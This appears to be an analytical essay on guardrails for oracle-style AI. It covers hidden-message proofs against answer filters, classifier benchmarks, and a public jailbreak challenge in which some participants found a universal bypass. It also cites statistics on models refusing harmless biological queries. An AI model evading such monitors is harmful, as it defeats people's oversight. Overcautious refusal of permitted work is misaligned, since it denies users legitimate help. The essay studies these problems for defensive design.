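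An oracle's guardrail screens answers, and the result for answer filters is stronger in one respect because it also covers filters that run longer than the model. For every model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. The proof hides a locked message in each answer, makes the harm depend on that message, and uses a lock that no efficient filter can open. Only an imaginary judge, which stands for what would really happen in the world, can tell which answers are harmful.

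The proof doesn't show that filters fail for every model, or for the harms people fear most. A thief has limited computing time too, so he could exploit a danger that no feasible calculation can reveal only if the generator had given him the key. A filter could catch nearly all ordinary dangerous answers and still fail against the model in the proof. Each of the Predictor's own answers is a single number that the prior and the data are meant to determine, which leaves little room for hidden messages. The result matters more for an outside generator that writes long passages.

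Ball and colleagues apply their argument directly to Scientist AI. They ask why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need a second one to check its answers, and why anyone would use an untrusted system if its guardrail must be as intelligent as the system itself. The check is needed because an honest oracle would still tell the bank's thief how to exploit the flaw. The second question is harder to answer, but the Predictor returns only probabilities, so people may still want another model to write the software repair.

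They also argue that in some situations the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out, so judging harm requires agency. For an oracle, that would mean releasing dangerous answers to see what happened. A guardrail can instead withhold any answer it can't assess, although it will then withhold some useful answers too.

### Can a world model include people?

Guaranteed safe AI replaces the harm estimate with a proof about a mathematical model of the world. In the draft paper *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a guardrail's world model has to cover what people believe and how they treat one another, as well as physics, because AI systems affect people's lives and institutions. For an oracle, modeling people is nearly the whole problem, since its answers affect the world only through people.

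Worden also wants the world model to be conventional software or symbolic AI, because he thinks nobody can form a usable theory of how a large neural network works. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that it works in those 120 cases. By this standard, no neural network, including LawZero's Predictor, could act as a certified guardrail.

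That goes too far. If testers randomly sample users' questions, 3,000 correct answers in a row show with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than about one in 1,000. But a thief who searches for failures will find them more often, so Worden's objection still applies to deliberate attacks, where a guardrail matters most.

His two requirements also conflict, because the more human behaviour a model covers, the harder it is to write down in a form that people can check. One of his examples suggests a way to reduce the problem. The safety case for a steam locomotive doesn't have to consider streets and beaches, because locomotives almost never leave the rails. Similarly, an oracle could use proofs only for claims about software, such as that a repair rejects every negative amount, and estimate how its readers will behave.

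Another reply is that the world model can be a set of theories, each with a probability, rather than a single description that everyone must accept. On this basis, Bengio and colleagues present their cautious bounds as a possible verifier for guaranteed safe AI. The certificate would cover uncertainty about people, but it would still depend on the true theory being in the set.

### How well do today's harm classifiers work?

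AI companies already screen their models' answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system for its Claude models. A written "constitution" lists what is allowed and what isn't, Claude generates examples of both, and engineers use the examples to train one classifier to screen questions and another to screen answers. The system is meant to stop *jailbreaks*, attempts to trick a model into giving answers its developer wants it to refuse.

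In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased computation by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems in tests where people tried to obtain answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. A breach was serious if people could use one method to get answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

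| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
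| A probe inside Claude that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Judging answers together with their questions halved the rate of serious breaches, which supports the idea that an answer's danger often can't be judged from its text alone. The last system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. The system first checks the model's internal activity with a *linear probe*, a simple formula for detecting signs of harmful content. In a month of traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier.

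The improvement is less certain than it appears from the table. The last system had one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts, and the 95% interval for its true rate, 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, includes the older system's rate. No participant found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the last system. Nobody in the test programme found such a method for the third system either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The older system in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the fall relative to that system was about a third.

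Most refusals can be mistakes even when the refusal rate is low. If one query in a million is dangerous, a classifier that blocks 0.05% of ten million queries blocks 5,000 of them, of which at most ten are dangerous. Some users will also get far more refusals than average. *BioFirewall* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 6.6% of harmless biological sequences and Claude Sonnet 5 with 37.6%, although these refusals may have come from the models themselves rather than from classifiers.

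If a harm predictor is slow, its judgment may come after the answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety reasoner asynchronously so that users don't have to wait.

These classifiers do a simpler job than a harm predictor. They recognise whether an exchange belongs to a forbidden category that people have already described. They don't forecast what will happen if somebody reads the answer, or compare that with what would happen if the system gave no answer. A classifier could recognise instructions for making a weapon without estimating whether a particular reader could follow them. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a predictor could judge a kind of danger that nobody has listed.

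The probe also shows how pursuing accuracy weakens the separation between predictor and generator. It needs little extra computation because it reuses the generator's own calculations, and it improves the result because its errors differ from the outside classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues suggest going further and using the classifier's signals directly in the model's choice of words. That could make the safeguard stronger, but the generator would no longer write its answers independently of the classifier.

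### Would a predictor learn more by investigating?

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system confined to prediction will be worse even at prediction than an agent, which can choose which data to study, how long to think about each question and which experiment to run next. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. Gwern also makes an economic argument that people will prefer systems that act because they want results more than advice.

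Choosing which data to collect can be a large advantage. Suppose a flaw entered the bank's software in one of 1,024 successive changes. An investigator who always tests the version in the middle of the remaining range will find the change in ten tests. A predictor that receives test results for versions in random order needs about 680 on average, because it has to see the versions immediately before and after the change. Gwern cites gains of 50% or more from well-chosen statistical experiments over simple designs that treat every option equally.

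But a predictor can choose tests without having goals for the outside world. An investigator can test old versions of software on an isolated computer, and LawZero's design permits searches and calculations that serve only to answer the current question more accurately. Modern neural networks also select which parts of their input to focus on, one of Gwern's examples, without affecting anything outside the computer. An oracle with a fixed predictor can therefore get much of the advantage of making such choices.

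The most useful experiment for judging harm would be to give people an answer and see what they do with it, but nobody can run it on an isolated copy of the public. Simulated readers might help, but they would be only as realistic as the model of people behind them. Gwern's claim that an agent never does worse also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to leave things alone, and it concerns performance, not safety. Still, the claim does show why a developer with a weak harm predictor would be tempted to let the predictor experiment.

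### The cost of standing still

A fixed predictor also becomes less accurate as the world changes. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude whose classifiers were not updated during the test. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. Real attackers would not have the automated grader that participants used to check their progress. Anthropic says that in normal use it could watch for such attempts and update the classifiers.

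That demonstration shows how attackers can learn about a fixed guard within a week. New dangers would weaken it more slowly. Suppose a predictor misses 1% of harmful answers on subjects its records cover and half of those on newer subjects. If newer subjects' share of harmful answers grows from zero by two percentage points a month, the predictor will miss about 13% of all harmful answers after a year.

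The scaffold can reduce this loss, without changing the Predictor's parameters, by giving the Predictor recent documents along with the question. A report on a new type of payment fraud could improve the Predictor's estimates the day it is published. But the scaffold has to find the right report, and the Predictor will still interpret it using what it learned from older records.

Anything more requires a new training run. The old version's effects may distort the new records, and each run is another chance to produce a dangerous Predictor. If that chance were one in 1,000 and the runs were independent, training a new version every year for ten years would give about a 1% chance of at least one dangerous version. Training one every month over the same ten years would give about an 11% chance.

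For urgent dangers, engineers can instead add a narrow rule to the scaffold, such as one that withholds every answer about a particular payment system until the bank repairs it. This leaves the Predictor unchanged, but it works only for dangers that someone has already noticed.
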